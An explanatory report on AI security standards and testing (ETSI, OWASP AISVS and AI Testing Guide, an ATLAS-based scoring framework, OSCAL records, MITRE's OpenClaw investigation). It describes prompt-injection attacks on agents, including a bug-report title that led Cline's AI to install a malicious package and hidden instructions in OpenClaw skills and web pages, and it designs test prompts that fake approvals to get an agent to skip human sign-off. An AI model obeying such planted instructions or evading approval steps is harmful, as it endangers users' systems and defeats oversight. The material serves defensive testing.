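ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a specification for repeated checking. ETSI (2026) describes it as a method for turning high-level regulatory requirements into measurable metrics and monitoring them automatically as a system changes. For the CV screener, the metric might be the share of weak CVs that a planted phrase gets through, measured after every quarterly retraining. Repeating the test would keep its result from going out of date. The provider would still need to justify the limit it sets for the metric, because a monitor with a limit of 50% would report compliance even if the phrase got almost half of the weak CVs through.

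Although EN 304 223 is called a "European Standard", it gives no presumption of conformity without a citation in the Official Journal under the AI Act. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and ETSI has published a mapping between the two. The same article identifies JTC 21 as responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. The CV screener's provider can use EN 304 223 now to find missing safeguards, and the hashes are worth publishing in any case. If an authority later questions whether the screener's resistance to poisoning was "appropriate", the provider will have to defend its own attack assumptions and threshold, so it should write down the reasons for both before it runs the test.

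## OWASP's verification standard and testing guide

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is written as a list of checks, whereas ETSI and the EU's lawmakers wrote requirements for companies to meet and left most of the checking for later. AISVS reached version 1.0 in 2026 and contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement begins with "Verify that". OWASP modelled it on its older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which covers ordinary applications. The chapters range from training data and input validation, through suppliers and agents, to adversarial robustness and logging.

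*序文*, the preface in a Japanese edition of a working draft, explains that requirements begin with "Verify that" to emphasise testability, and that the drafters left out subjective or aspirational guidance. Auditors can establish conformance "through testing, inspection, or audit", so a requirement with this wording doesn't necessarily call for a test in the sense used here.

### Levels of assurance

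Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3, and OWASP recommends that most production systems aim for at least Level 2. The last column below shows the number of requirements at each level in *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the April 2026 draft of the chapter on agents. OWASP changed some of the draft's wording and numbering before release.

| Level | Intended for | Requirements in the draft agent chapter |
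|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every AI system, including internal tools | 12 |
| 2 | Production systems, and systems that handle personal data or make consequential decisions | 22 |
| 3 | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other high-value targets | 11 |

The draft's section on human approval shows what the higher levels add. Suppose a software company runs an agent that reads bug reports from the public, writes fixes and can merge them into the product. At Level 1, the software around the agent must block privileged or irreversible actions until a person approves them. The Level 2 requirements close off ways to cheat that approval:

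- The approver sees the complete command, because an attacker could hide the harmful part at the end of a long one.
- The approval covers only those exact details, so nobody can change the target after the approver clicks.
- The approval works once, so an attacker can't replay it.
- The approval expires after a set time.

Level 3 adds a tested way to undo the action, where undoing it is feasible.

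*The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog post about the draft, describes how an agent like this one exposed Cline, a popular AI coding tool, to attack by outsiders. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a bug report could make the project's AI system install a malicious package, which would tamper with files that the project's automated jobs reuse. An attacker could then steal the credentials used to publish Cline's releases.

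### What OWASP left out

OWASP states that AISVS is not a governance framework or a risk assessment method and does not recommend products. For governance, it refers readers to the EU AI Act's compliance guides, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ASVS, not AISVS, covers flaws that AI systems share with other software, such as weak session management.

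This division of labour affects the approval requirement. The April draft assigned the policy on which decisions count as high-risk, and who may approve them, to section C14.2. Version 1.0 ends at chapter 12, and none of its chapter titles mentions human oversight. The software company still has to decide whether merging a one-line fix needs approval. Until it does, a tester can't tell whether the agent's software blocks the right actions.

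A company that rents its model will also find requirements it can't meet itself, such as those on training data. A company that only sends questions to someone else's model controls little of what the standard covers, while one that builds its own agent runs nearly everything covered by the agent chapter, which had 45 requirements in the draft. For requirements a company can't meet itself, OWASP suggests quoting the specific text to vendors during procurement. A vendor's answer is weaker evidence than a test, but "show us how you meet this requirement" is harder to evade than "is your model secure?"

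### Identifiers that move

The full identifier v1.0-C9.4.3 means version 1.0, chapter 9, section 4, requirement 3. OWASP advises people to include the version because the same number can refer to different requirements in different versions. For example, 9.4.3 was about audit logs that reveal tampering in the April draft, but in version 1.0 it reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

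OWASP takes an identifier without a version to mean the latest edition. A supplier that signed a contract in April to "meet AISVS 9.4.3" would have promised a tamper-evident log. After the release, its customer could read the same clause as a promise to replace credentials. OWASP locks the text of each release, so a reference that includes the version stays fixed. Work on version 1.01 has begun, and OWASP's policy allows such minor versions to add, remove and edit requirements.

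### Three ways to settle a requirement

A tester can check some requirements by reading the configuration. Others require exercising the system, and a third group can't be tested until the organisation supplies a value. The examples below illustrate all three with requirements about agents, because the agent chapter touches on most of the standard's other subjects. The first four come from the April draft. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* describes the fifth, which is in version 1.0's chapter on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data.

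| Subject | Requirement, in short | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity (draft 9.4.1) | Each agent has its own cryptographic identity and doesn't use a person's login | Reading the configuration |
| Input validation (draft 9.5.2) | The system rejects messages that are malformed, too large or contain unknown fields | Exercising the system |
| Supply chain (draft 9.3.4) | The system checks the integrity of a tool's package before loading it | Exercising the system |
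| Logging (draft 9.4.3) | The audit log reveals tampering | Exercising the system |
| Adversarial robustness (1.0, MCP chapter) | The system screens tool responses for hidden instructions before the model sees them | Exercising the system, once the organisation has set a threshold |
| Credentials (v1.0-C9.4.3) | Agent credentials rotate on a defined schedule | A value from the organisation, then both of the other methods |

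**Agent identity.** The reviewer compares the list of running agents with the list of identities. Each agent needs its own identity, so twelve agents with nine identities fail the check. The check can miss an agent that uses a developer's login when its own stops working, so it's also worth searching the merge history for changes made under a developer's name while that developer was on holiday.

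**Input validation.** A schema defines which fields a message may contain and what type of value belongs in each. The tester sends one message with an extra field, one with text in place of a number and one that is far too large, along with a few valid messages that the system should accept. A single attempt at each is enough, as with the broker's mail service. This check wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cline, because a bug report's title is supposed to contain text and the attacker's instructions were text.

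To test supply chain controls, the tester offers the system a package with an altered file, an unsigned package, and a package with a valid signature from an unknown publisher. The third is the most revealing because someone who publishes a malicious package can sign it and supply a correct checksum. The integrity check then confirms only that the malicious package wasn't altered on the way. The draft requirement gives signatures and checksums as examples but doesn't specify whose signatures to accept. The company therefore has to keep a list of trusted publishers, and the tester needs that list before judging the third result.

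One logging method that the draft accepts is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. If an intruder edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. A tester can check this by editing one record in a copy of the log, but should also try two attacks that the chain alone can't detect. An intruder who can write to the whole file can recompute every hash from record 500 onwards, or delete the last twenty records, which leaves a shorter chain with no break in it. Detecting these attacks requires something stored outside the file, such as a copy of the latest hash and the record count on another machine.

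A neighbouring draft requirement is that the records contain enough detail to reconstruct an action, including the initiating user, the tool's parameters, any approval and the outcome. A team can test this by giving the log to someone who wasn't involved and asking them to reconstruct ten actions from it.

**Adversarial robustness.** A reviewer who checked only the configuration would mark this requirement as met once the screening was on, so a trial is needed to see what it catches. If the screening stops 96 of 100 planted instructions, the company still has to decide whether 96 is enough. A fixed set of instructions is also weak evidence of how the screening would perform against an attacker who adapts, as Nasr and colleagues found with filters.

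*Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt*, by the security consultancy Blueinfy, describes using AISVS in design reviews as a questionnaire that developers answer while they are still designing the system. Blueinfy credits the practice with fewer redesigns and less repair work, but it gives no figures and sells the practice as part of its services. A questionnaire suits this stage because there is no system to test yet. The answers only describe what developers intend to build, so a tester has to check the system once it exists.

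### Filling in the schedule

An organisation could satisfy v1.0-C9.4.3 with a ten-year schedule, just as it could satisfy NIST's wording while updating its list of banned passwords only every five years.

At least seven of the 45 requirements in the draft agent chapter leave a number open in this way. They include the lifetime of an approval, the time allowed for shutting down all agents, and the budgets for how long an agent runs and how much it spends. The draft requires the software that runs the agent to enforce these budgets. A spending cap at the point where requests enter the system doesn't count, because an agent can multiply its own work after that point. But a company whose software enforced a limit of a million dollars per task would comply.

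OWASP gives a specific value where current technology supplies an obvious one. Its draft requirement on encrypted channels between agents names TLS 1.3 or later as an example of a suitable protocol. Credential rotation has no obvious interval because agents' needs differ. An agent that exists for one ten-minute task could use a credential that expires when the task ends, while one that controls equipment at a remote site might lose contact if its credential expired during a network outage.

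The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises that a credential should expire in less time than the organisation takes to detect a problem. Expiry only helps if it comes before someone notices the theft and cancels the key. The Alliance therefore considers a one-year expiry useless when detection takes three days. By that rule, if the software company normally detects misuse in three days, its credentials would need to expire in less than three.

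Published examples of rotation periods are much longer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI identity security compliance checklist* suggests automatic rotation and gives 90 days as an example. A rule in a small open-source tool, *zt_id_024 — Service principal credentials not rotated within 90 days*, flags the passwords of software accounts at the same age. The rule cites IA-5(1), the NIST control from the password example, but that control sets no maximum age, so an auditor couldn't trace the 90 days to it.

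The two approaches make different assumptions about detection. Some thefts go unnoticed, and then only expiry ends the thief's access. If the company always noticed a theft within three days, a 90-day expiry would add nothing. A key stolen at a random time has, on average, half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and five years for a ten-year one. The company should therefore base the expiry interval on the thefts it would miss and on how much an attacker could do with that agent's permissions before the key expires.

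Suppose it chooses seven days. The requirement then becomes a control test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A list of every agent credential, with its date of issue |
| Procedure | Read the age of each credential; then rotate one and use the old one to request a file |
| Pass criterion | No credential is older than seven days; the server refuses the old credential and accepts the new one |
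| Evidence | The list, both requests with the server's responses, and the date |
| Retest when | The company adds an agent, changes its credential system or revises the interval |

The second half of the procedure matters because a system can issue a new key every week, on schedule, and leave the old ones working. Anyone who steals a key can then keep using it indefinitely.

The test still doesn't cover emergencies. The April draft combined the schedule with rotation "on compromise indicators" and rapid revocation, but v1.0-C9.4.3 covers only the schedule. The company should still test revocation by cancelling a trial credential and timing how long it keeps working. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a tested revocation path "measured in seconds", and points out that an organisation that has never tried revocation doesn't know how long it takes.

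Rotation was also a Level 3 requirement in the draft, so a company aiming for Level 2, which OWASP recommends for most production systems, wouldn't have needed a rotation schedule. The credentials at risk in the Cline case were for publishing releases, so a company that applied the requirement literally, only to agents' identities, could leave keys like those unchanged for years.

### The research wiki

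OWASP supplements the 191 requirements with a 60-page research wiki, which has a three-column entry for each requirement.

"Threat Mitigated" lists the attack techniques, published vulnerabilities and real incidents that the control defends against. This helps a team decide whether a requirement applies to its system. "Verification Approach" gives audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect, which SP 800-53A's test entries lack. "Gaps & Notes" lists maturity ratings for available tools, open research questions and implementation caveats.

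The third column is useful because the standard words all its requirements with equal confidence. It uses "Verify that" both for hash chain checks, which rest on decades-old cryptography, and for prompt injection defences, which researchers keep breaking. Someone who reads only the requirements may give a pass on each equal weight. A team can avoid this by copying the wiki's maturity rating into the test record next to each result, so that a manager can see which passes depend on immature tools.

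OWASP presents the wiki as context beyond the requirement text, and the wiki can change at any time while the released standard stays locked. An auditor who follows the steps in the second column should include a dated copy of them in the evidence. Otherwise, someone who repeats the audit six months later may follow different steps and get a different result.

### The AI Testing Guide

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is a separate project that starts from the test procedure. It has 32 tests in four layers. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, a guide from the security company SecureLayer7, dates version 1.0 to November 2025.

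| Layer | Identifiers | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Application | AITG-APP-01 to AITG-APP-14 | Prompt injection; sensitive data leaks; limits on agents' behaviour; over-reliance on AI |
| Model | AITG-MOD-01 to AITG-MOD-07 | Evasion; poisoned training sets; goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | AITG-INF-01 to AITG-INF-06 | Supply chain tampering; resource exhaustion; theft of a model during development |
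| Data | AITG-DAT-01 to AITG-DAT-05 | Exposure of training data; diversity of the data set; data minimisation and consent |

Tests aren't always in the layer where a newcomer would look. For example, the provider of the CV screener would find the test for poisoned training records, AITG-MOD-03, under the model layer, and a related test on fine-tuning under infrastructure. It's safer to read all 32 test names than to pick a layer first. Some tests also go beyond security, such as those on biased content, over-reliance and explainability, which are about whether people should trust a system even when nobody is attacking it.

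The guide puts a chapter on threat modelling before the tests, so a team is meant to diagram the system and choose the relevant threats first, much as the insurance broker did. *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, by the training company Practical DevSecOps, spreads the work over a system's life. Developers test for poisoning and bias before training, scan code and dependencies during development, run tests such as AITG-APP-01 before release, and monitor the system in production.

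Practical DevSecOps also describes a test for training data leaks that uses marker tokens. If the tokens appear in the model's output, it considers this "definitive proof" of a leak. The method resembles the broker's use of invented customers. The absence of the tokens doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have memorised other records, or may reveal the tokens to someone who asks differently.

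OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for young projects, so teams should expect changes. Version 1 came out before AISVS 1.0, so it can't refer to the final AISVS identifiers. A team that wants to use both has to map the guide to AISVS itself.

### From a governance sentence to a test case

Suppose the software company's AI policy includes the sentence "A person must approve every high-impact action that an AI agent takes." The nearest AISVS requirement in the April draft is 9.2.1, on human approval, and Beard confirms that version 1.0 still covers this for high-impact actions. The company tests this with AITG-APP-01, on prompt injection, because an employee or someone with an employee's stolen password might try to get the agent to skip the approval step.

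The first join, from the sentence to the requirement, depends on how the company interprets "high-impact". The draft requirement covers "privileged or irreversible actions", with examples such as merging code, moving money, changing users' access, deleting data and notifying outsiders. The company could adopt that list, but the attack on Cline began when a package was installed, which few people would call high-impact. If the company adds installations, developers will have to approve dozens a day and will soon stop reading them. If it doesn't, the approval step won't stop that kind of attack at its start, and the company will have to rely on other controls, such as running the agent's tools in isolation.

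It also has to define "a person". Under the draft's wording, the developer who asked for a change could approve it, but the policy was probably meant to require a second person. The security team shouldn't settle either question alone, because the answers change what the policy means.

For the second join, from the requirement to the test case, the company has to choose which attacker to test. AITG-APP-01 suits an attacker who types to the agent, such as an employee. Hostile bug reports fall under AITG-APP-02, on indirect prompt injection, though AITG-APP-06, on the limits of agents' behaviour, would also be a reasonable choice. If the company starts with the employee, the public route stays untested until it also runs AITG-APP-02. The company then has to set the number of trials and the pass criterion, using the same arithmetic as in the broker's case.

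| Part of the test | The company's version for AITG-APP-01 |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether text typed by a logged-in developer can get a change merged without approval |
| Procedure | In a copy of the system, type 200 different prompts, each in a new session; some assert that the security lead has already approved, others plead an emergency or ask for the merge in small steps; then request ten merges with genuine approval |
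| Expected result | No merge without approval, and all ten approved merges go through |

The prompts that contain a claim of approval test for a specific design fault, in which the approval step accepts the agent's own report that someone has approved. If the company's approval step has this fault, one of these prompts will probably expose it. Under another draft requirement, 9.6.4, ordinary software must make every access decision, and nothing the model writes, such as "the user is allowed to do this", may override it.

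If the test produces no unapproved merges, the company still needs to know how often the agent attempted one. If the agent attempted a merge in 30 of the 200 sessions and the software blocked all 30, the approval step worked 30 times. If the agent refused every prompt, the approval step never ran, so the result is evidence about the model but not about the control that the requirement describes. The tester would then have to call the merge service directly, as the broker's tester did with the mail service. The record should give the number of attempted merges alongside the number that succeeded, because both cases would otherwise be recorded as "0 of 200".

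## An assessment compiled from ATLAS into rules

The software company in the last example matched its policy sentence to a requirement, and the requirement to a test, by hand. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently at each step. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a program meant to remove this variation. The program uses scores for a project's safeguards to work out how feasible an attack would be with each ATLAS technique. The same scores always give the same result, and a reader can trace each result back to the file that supports it.

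MITRE's SAFE-AI table also links threats to controls, but it leaves assessors to decide how much a missing control matters, whereas a program needs an exact rule for that.

### Scoring the files

The framework has 62 controls. For each one, a human assessor opens the files that could contain evidence and assigns a score from 0 to 3, using a rubric like this:

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
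| Rate limits on queries | None | One static limit | A limit for each customer | Limits that adapt to use |
| Version pinning | Versions float | Partial | Pinned, not verified | Pinned and verified |
| Vulnerability scanning | Never | Ad hoc | Scheduled | Scheduled, and failures block merges |

Version pinning fixes the exact version of every outside package, so an update can't bring in altered code unnoticed. The assessor scores a control 0 if they find no evidence for it. Missing evidence therefore counts against the project, as it does in NIST's assessments.

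### From scores to feasibility levels

ATLAS links techniques to mitigations but leaves two kinds of decision to Huang and colleagues. They map each mitigation to some of the 62 controls, labelling some of those controls mandatory and others compensating. They also sort each technique's mitigations into core ones, which block the main way the attack works, and optional ones, such as monitoring, which add further protection.

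The program computes the strength *μ* of a mitigation as

*μ* = min(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the lowest score among its mandatory controls and *b* is the highest score among its compensating controls. A group with no controls in it counts as 3.

Four rules then turn strengths into a feasibility level for the technique. The program starts at level 3 and stops at the first rule that applies.

| Feasibility | Condition |
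|---|---|
| 3 (most feasible) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | Every core mitigation has at least 1, and either a core one has exactly 1 or an optional one has 0 |
| 1 | Every core mitigation has at least 2, and either a core one has exactly 2 or an optional one has 1 |
| 0 (least feasible) | Every core mitigation has 3, and every optional one has at least 2 |

These rules reduce to a single formula. If *c* is the strength of the weakest core mitigation and *o* that of the weakest optional one, then

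*F* = max(3 − *c*, 2 − *o*, 0).

Optional mitigations therefore still matter a good deal. A project with perfect core mitigations gets a 2 if it is missing one optional mitigation, the same score as a project whose weakest core mitigation barely exists.

Suppose a company wants to know how easily someone could copy its model by querying it. The mapping in this example is invented because Huang and colleagues don't print theirs, but the scores follow their rubric. The only core mitigation is limiting queries. Its mandatory controls are access control and rate limits, and its compensating control is abuse detection, which spots and suppresses suspicious query patterns.

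| Situation | Access control | Rate limits | Abuse detection | Strength | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After the company adopts adaptive rate limits | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After it then switches abuse detection off | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The 1 in the second row holds only if no optional mitigation has strength 0. If one does, feasibility stays at 2 and the result doesn't reflect the work on rate limits.

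The third row looks odd because both mandatory controls are perfect and the technique still gets the worst level. In ordinary security usage, a compensating control stands in for a required one that an organisation can't meet, but under this formula it never does. If a mandatory control scores 0, the mitigation has strength 0 however good the compensating controls are. A weak compensating control also lowers the mitigation's strength, even when the mandatory controls are strong. If the company had left abuse detection off the list, the strength in the third row would be 3.

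The formula means "all of these, and at least one of those", which is a sensible rule for some mitigations. But "compensating" usually describes a substitute, so someone filling in the mapping with that meaning in mind will list a substitute as compensating to give the project credit for it. Doing this can lower the score but never raise it.

### What the proofs cover

An error in one compiled rule would be easy to miss when there are dozens of techniques. Huang and colleagues checked the rules with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They used it to look for scores that would break any of four properties.

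| Property | Meaning | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Every strength and every feasibility level lies between 0 and 3 | 86 |
| Totality | Every combination of scores gives each technique a level | 54 |
| Ordered consistency | The program returns the highest level whose rule applies | 108 |
| Monotonicity | Raising a control's score never raises feasibility | 54 |

The rule base had 32 mitigations and 54 techniques, which required 302 searches, or "proof obligations" (32 + 5 × 54). The solver found no counterexample. This is stronger than trying examples, because even 15 controls with four levels each allow about a billion combinations of scores, and the solver rules out a violation in all of them.

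This result is unsurprising for such simple rules, because raising a score can't lower *c* or *o* and therefore can't raise *F*. The solver is still worth running because it checks the compiled code, and Huang and colleagues require a new run whenever somebody changes the mapping.

These checks don't show that the mapping is right. If somebody linked "limit queries" to the project's policy for receiving vulnerability reports and forgot rate limits, all 302 searches would still find no problems, because a better reporting policy would never raise the feasibility of copying the model and every combination would still produce a level.

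One control in the published rubric may be scored backwards. It records whether a language model accepts untrusted input, on a scale from 0 for "closed" to 3 for "fully open", although 3 is supposed to be the strongest score. Unless the program reverses that scale, it would count opening a system to hostile text as an improvement, and the monotonicity proof would guarantee that the change never made an attack look easier. The evaluation didn't score this control, so its results are unaffected.

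### Five projects and a simulated hardening

Huang and colleagues tried the program on five open-source projects. KServe and TorchServe run trained models as services, vLLM does the same for large language models, Ultralytics makes image-recognition software, and Cassava Example is a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves.

They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because most of the others leave no trace in public code. The 15 cover areas such as access, dependencies, vulnerability reports and monitoring. None covers jailbreak tests, poisoned training data or filters against prompt injection.

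The program assessed a technique if at least one of its ATLAS mitigations mapped to one of the 15, which gave the 54 techniques. A technique for which ATLAS lists no mitigation therefore gets no level, so an attack without a listed defence is missing from the results, although one might expect it at the top.

To compare projects, Huang and colleagues multiply each technique's feasibility by its impact and add up the products. Impact runs from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe), and in real use the system's owner would set it for each technique. Huang and colleagues set it to 2 for every technique because public code doesn't show who relies on a project or for what. The index is therefore twice the sum of the feasibility levels, with a maximum of 54 × 3 × 2 = 324, and it gives an attack that wastes some computing time the same weight as an equally feasible one that steals the model.

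They then simulated a round of hardening without changing any software. On the score sheet, they set eight of the controls to 3, including version pinning, vulnerability scanning and incident response.

| Project | Index | Techniques at level 3 | Techniques at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 → 184 | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 |
| vLLM | 232 → 210 | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| TorchServe | 268 → 230 | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
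| Ultralytics | 298 → 256 | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 |
| Cassava Example | 324 → 266 | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 |

The worst-case score, the highest product for any single technique, was 6 for every project before and after hardening. For KServe, hardening moved seven techniques from level 1 to level 0 but left all 19 at level 3. KServe still scored 0 for abuse detection, threat modelling, asset inventory and audit trail, and one missing core mitigation is enough to keep a technique at level 3. This is probably the most useful kind of result the program gives, because it would show KServe's developers that more work on the eight controls won't affect the attacks the program rates as easiest.

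Cassava Example improved most because it started at 0 on every control. After the simulated hardening, each of its controls scored either 0 or 3, so readers can also infer something about the unprinted mapping from its results. Only nine techniques can reach the lowest level through the eight controls alone. For 43 of the 54 techniques, at least one core mitigation depends on something other than those controls.

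The Ultralytics row may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues marked five controls "not applicable" to it, including all four on access to a public interface. Of the ten controls they did score, only two got 0, and vLLM has 0 for the same two. Yet Ultralytics starts with 42 techniques at level 3 and vLLM with 25. Most likely, the program counted "not applicable" as 0, which would penalise software for lacking controls that don't apply to it.

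### Real changes in two forks

Changing numbers on a score sheet shows little more than how the formula behaves, so Huang and colleagues also made forks of KServe and vLLM, which are copies that anyone can alter without affecting the original. They gave each fork an automated software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components, and a code scan with the tool CodeQL. They then scored the forks from scratch, using the files.

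The SBOM score rose from 0 to 2 in both projects. The scanning score rose from 0 to 3 in KServe and from 2 to 3 in vLLM. In each project, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0, which takes two points off the index. The program does respond to real engineering work, but by less than a manager who had approved two new safeguards might expect.

It's less clear that the forks earned the scanning score. A 3 requires that failures block merges, but the only evidence cited is a workflow file. On GitHub, a repository setting outside that file determines whether a failed scan blocks a merge. The score also doesn't depend on what the scan finds, so a fork whose scanner lists forty serious flaws would score as well as one whose scanner finds none.

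### The people and the files behind the scores

Huang and colleagues hold that once the rubric is fixed, the content of the files determines the scores. Their own check only partly supports this. A second assessor independently scored KServe and vLLM from the same files, and the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores (60%). They differed by one level on 11 of the other 12.

Huang and colleagues argue that differences this small are unlikely to change the results much. But seven of the twelve disagreements were between 0 and a higher score, so the assessors disagreed about whether the control existed at all, and that difference can send a technique to level 3. The largest gap was over vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues don't report what the program returns for the second assessor's scores. Running it on those scores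 would have taken a few minutes and settled the matter directly.

Their rule for settling disagreements was to keep the lower score if the evidence remained ambiguous. However, they used the first assessor's score as the baseline in all twelve cases, including the five where it was the higher one.

For ten of the 15 controls, an assessor is allowed to look only at documents, such as a project's README (its introductory page) or its security policy. In NIST's terms this is examination, and nobody runs an attack at any stage. A README can accurately describe role-based access even if the bank that installs the software leaves that feature switched off. A project could also raise several scores quickly just by writing better documents.

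The full rubric includes controls for jailbreak tests and penetration tests, but it gives credit for testing regardless of the results. "Routine automated" jailbreak tests score 3 even if the model consistently fails half of them. Assessors could use test results in the framework if the rubric had a pass criterion. For instance, a score of 3 could require the upper bound on the violation rate over the past three months to be below 1%. The broker's test of its email assistant would supply that bound.

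### How much depends on the mapping

Huang and colleagues also ran the program with two other ways of combining controls. The strict version requires every mapped control, while the permissive version requires any one of them. They consider all three methods reasonable.

| How controls combine | KServe's index | Cassava Example's index |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 198 → 184 | 324 → 266 |
| Strict | 324 → 324 | 324 → 324 |
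| Permissive | 192 → 172 | 324 → 248 |

Under the strict rule, all five projects get the maximum score, and the simulated hardening doesn't lower it. Switching KServe from the original rule to the strict one adds 126 points, nine times what the hardening removed. Two auditors using different rules could therefore report very different risks from identical score sheets, even if each could reproduce their own calculations exactly.

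Huang and colleagues suggest treating a mapping as too strict if, for example, it puts more than 90% of techniques at level 3 for most of a sample of projects. This keeps the results spread out enough to compare projects, but it can't show which mapping is correct. The sampled projects might really be easy to attack, in which case the strict mapping would be right. Finding out would require actual attacks. Researchers could install a hardened copy of KServe, attempt some of the nine techniques at level 0 and some of the 19 at level 3, and see whether the level 3 techniques succeed more often. Until then, a level of 0 means only that the files mention everything the mapping asks for.

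The framework is easier to recommend for tracking one system over time. All the human decisions go into a single versioned file with a change log, and each report records the file's fingerprint, so an auditor can rerun last year's assessment and get the same result. A company could run the program before every release and ask why any technique had moved up.

However, the company would have to keep the mapping current. The evaluation used ATLAS 5.1.1, from November 2025. Cunningham and Dotter count more than ten new mitigations among the additions MITRE's Secure AI project helped make, and a person has to choose the controls for each one and decide where it is core. When the catalogue and the system have both changed, the company should also run the old version of the system under the new rules so that it can tell which change affected the result.

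### Evidence in a format that software can read

Huang and colleagues' program returns levels, but someone still has to decide which level is acceptable. Other work puts the threshold in the record itself, using the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format in which organisations write controls, test plans and results so that software can read them. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) compares OSCAL to the standard shipping container, because any tool that handles the format can take in another tool's records. NIST already publishes SP 800-53 and its assessment procedures in OSCAL.

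Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, extend OSCAL with 16 fields for AI. These include the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold, and whether a failure should lead to a log entry, a warning or a halt. They tried it on a medical imaging model and on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 German loan records. Three of the credit model's five checks were:

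| Check | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of outcomes between men and women in the training data | Above 0.80 | 0.818 | Pass |
| The same ratio between age groups | Above 0.50 | 0.286 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.70 | 0.795 | Pass |

The failure produced a record of the metric, its value and the threshold, and an open item for somebody to fix. In blocking mode, the program would have stopped the training. Unlike a feasibility level, the result is a pass or fail against a threshold that someone chose beforehand and had to justify. For the ratio between men and women, the stated justification is a rule of thumb from the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.

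A tidy assessment can still be unsound. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report rates for men and women with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail the 0.80 threshold, and they don't explain why this differs from 0.818. An auditor would need the underlying data and the exact definition of the metric to tell which figure is right. The field for reasons also accepts any text, though an empty or weak entry is at least easy to spot.

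The checks cover fairness and accuracy but not attacks, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave language models to future work. The format does allow security tests, however. For example, the provider of the CV screener could record the 2% limit for invisible keywords, its reason for choosing that figure, and the rate measured after each retraining.

How widely such records will spread is uncertain. Cilla Ugarte, who founded the company that maintains the tool, and her co-authors write that OSCAL is mandatory for all cloud services approved by FedRAMP, the programme that clears them for US government use. But according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), services on its traditional route will have to supply comprehensive machine-readable data only if they are at the high level, starting in 2027, and the programme won't dictate the structure. FedRAMP's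 own OSCAL work was shut down in 2025, according to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026).

FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, relies on automated checks and requires machine-readable data from every applicant. FedRAMP lists consistent data files and a clear definition of what counts as a failed check among the practices that significantly sped up reviews in its pilot.

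## How red teams use the catalogues

Huang and colleagues' program estimates from a project's files how feasible an attack would be, while a red team tries the attack. The software company whose agent fixes bugs still needs that kind of test. It has checked whether a logged-in developer can persuade the agent to skip the approval step, but not whether an outsider can do so by filing a bug report. Suppose the company hires a red team for ten working days. The team starts by reading what researchers and attackers have already done to similar agents.

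### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and acts on its user's systems without continuous human oversight. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons they download from a public registry. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases from a ten-day period and published its report six days after the last one.

| Case | Date | What researchers showed |
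|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet, and through them an outsider could read stored credentials and take over the agent |
| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | A skill with a malicious prompt hidden in it could run code on the user's system |
| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | One click on a link let an attacker change the agent's settings, switch off its confirmation step and run commands on the computer itself |
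| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page made the agent run a script, which added the attacker's instructions to later system prompts |

MITRE broke the cases down into ATLAS techniques, seven of them new, and drew the attack paths on one graph to see which techniques recurred. The common ones included prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026) calls them "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, which announced the work. If several attack paths depend on one technique, a control that stops it should block them all.

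"Chokepoint" is a slight overstatement. According to MITRE's summary, the one-click attack involved no prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Security researchers also carried out all four attacks, so the counts partly reflect what they chose to try.

The company can still use the cases to write regression tests, which a team reruns after every change to make sure that an old fault hasn't come back. For the case of 3 February, the steps are:

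| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | A web page makes the agent run a script (AML.CS0051) |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| Weakness | The agent carries out instructions that it finds in search results, messages and skills |
| Mitigation in ATLAS | Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data |
| Control | Once a session has read outside text, the software around the model refuses to run any command until the user approves that exact command |
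| Regression test | A script stands in for the model and requests a command after reading a web page; the software must refuse it, and must allow the same command in a session that has read nothing from outside |

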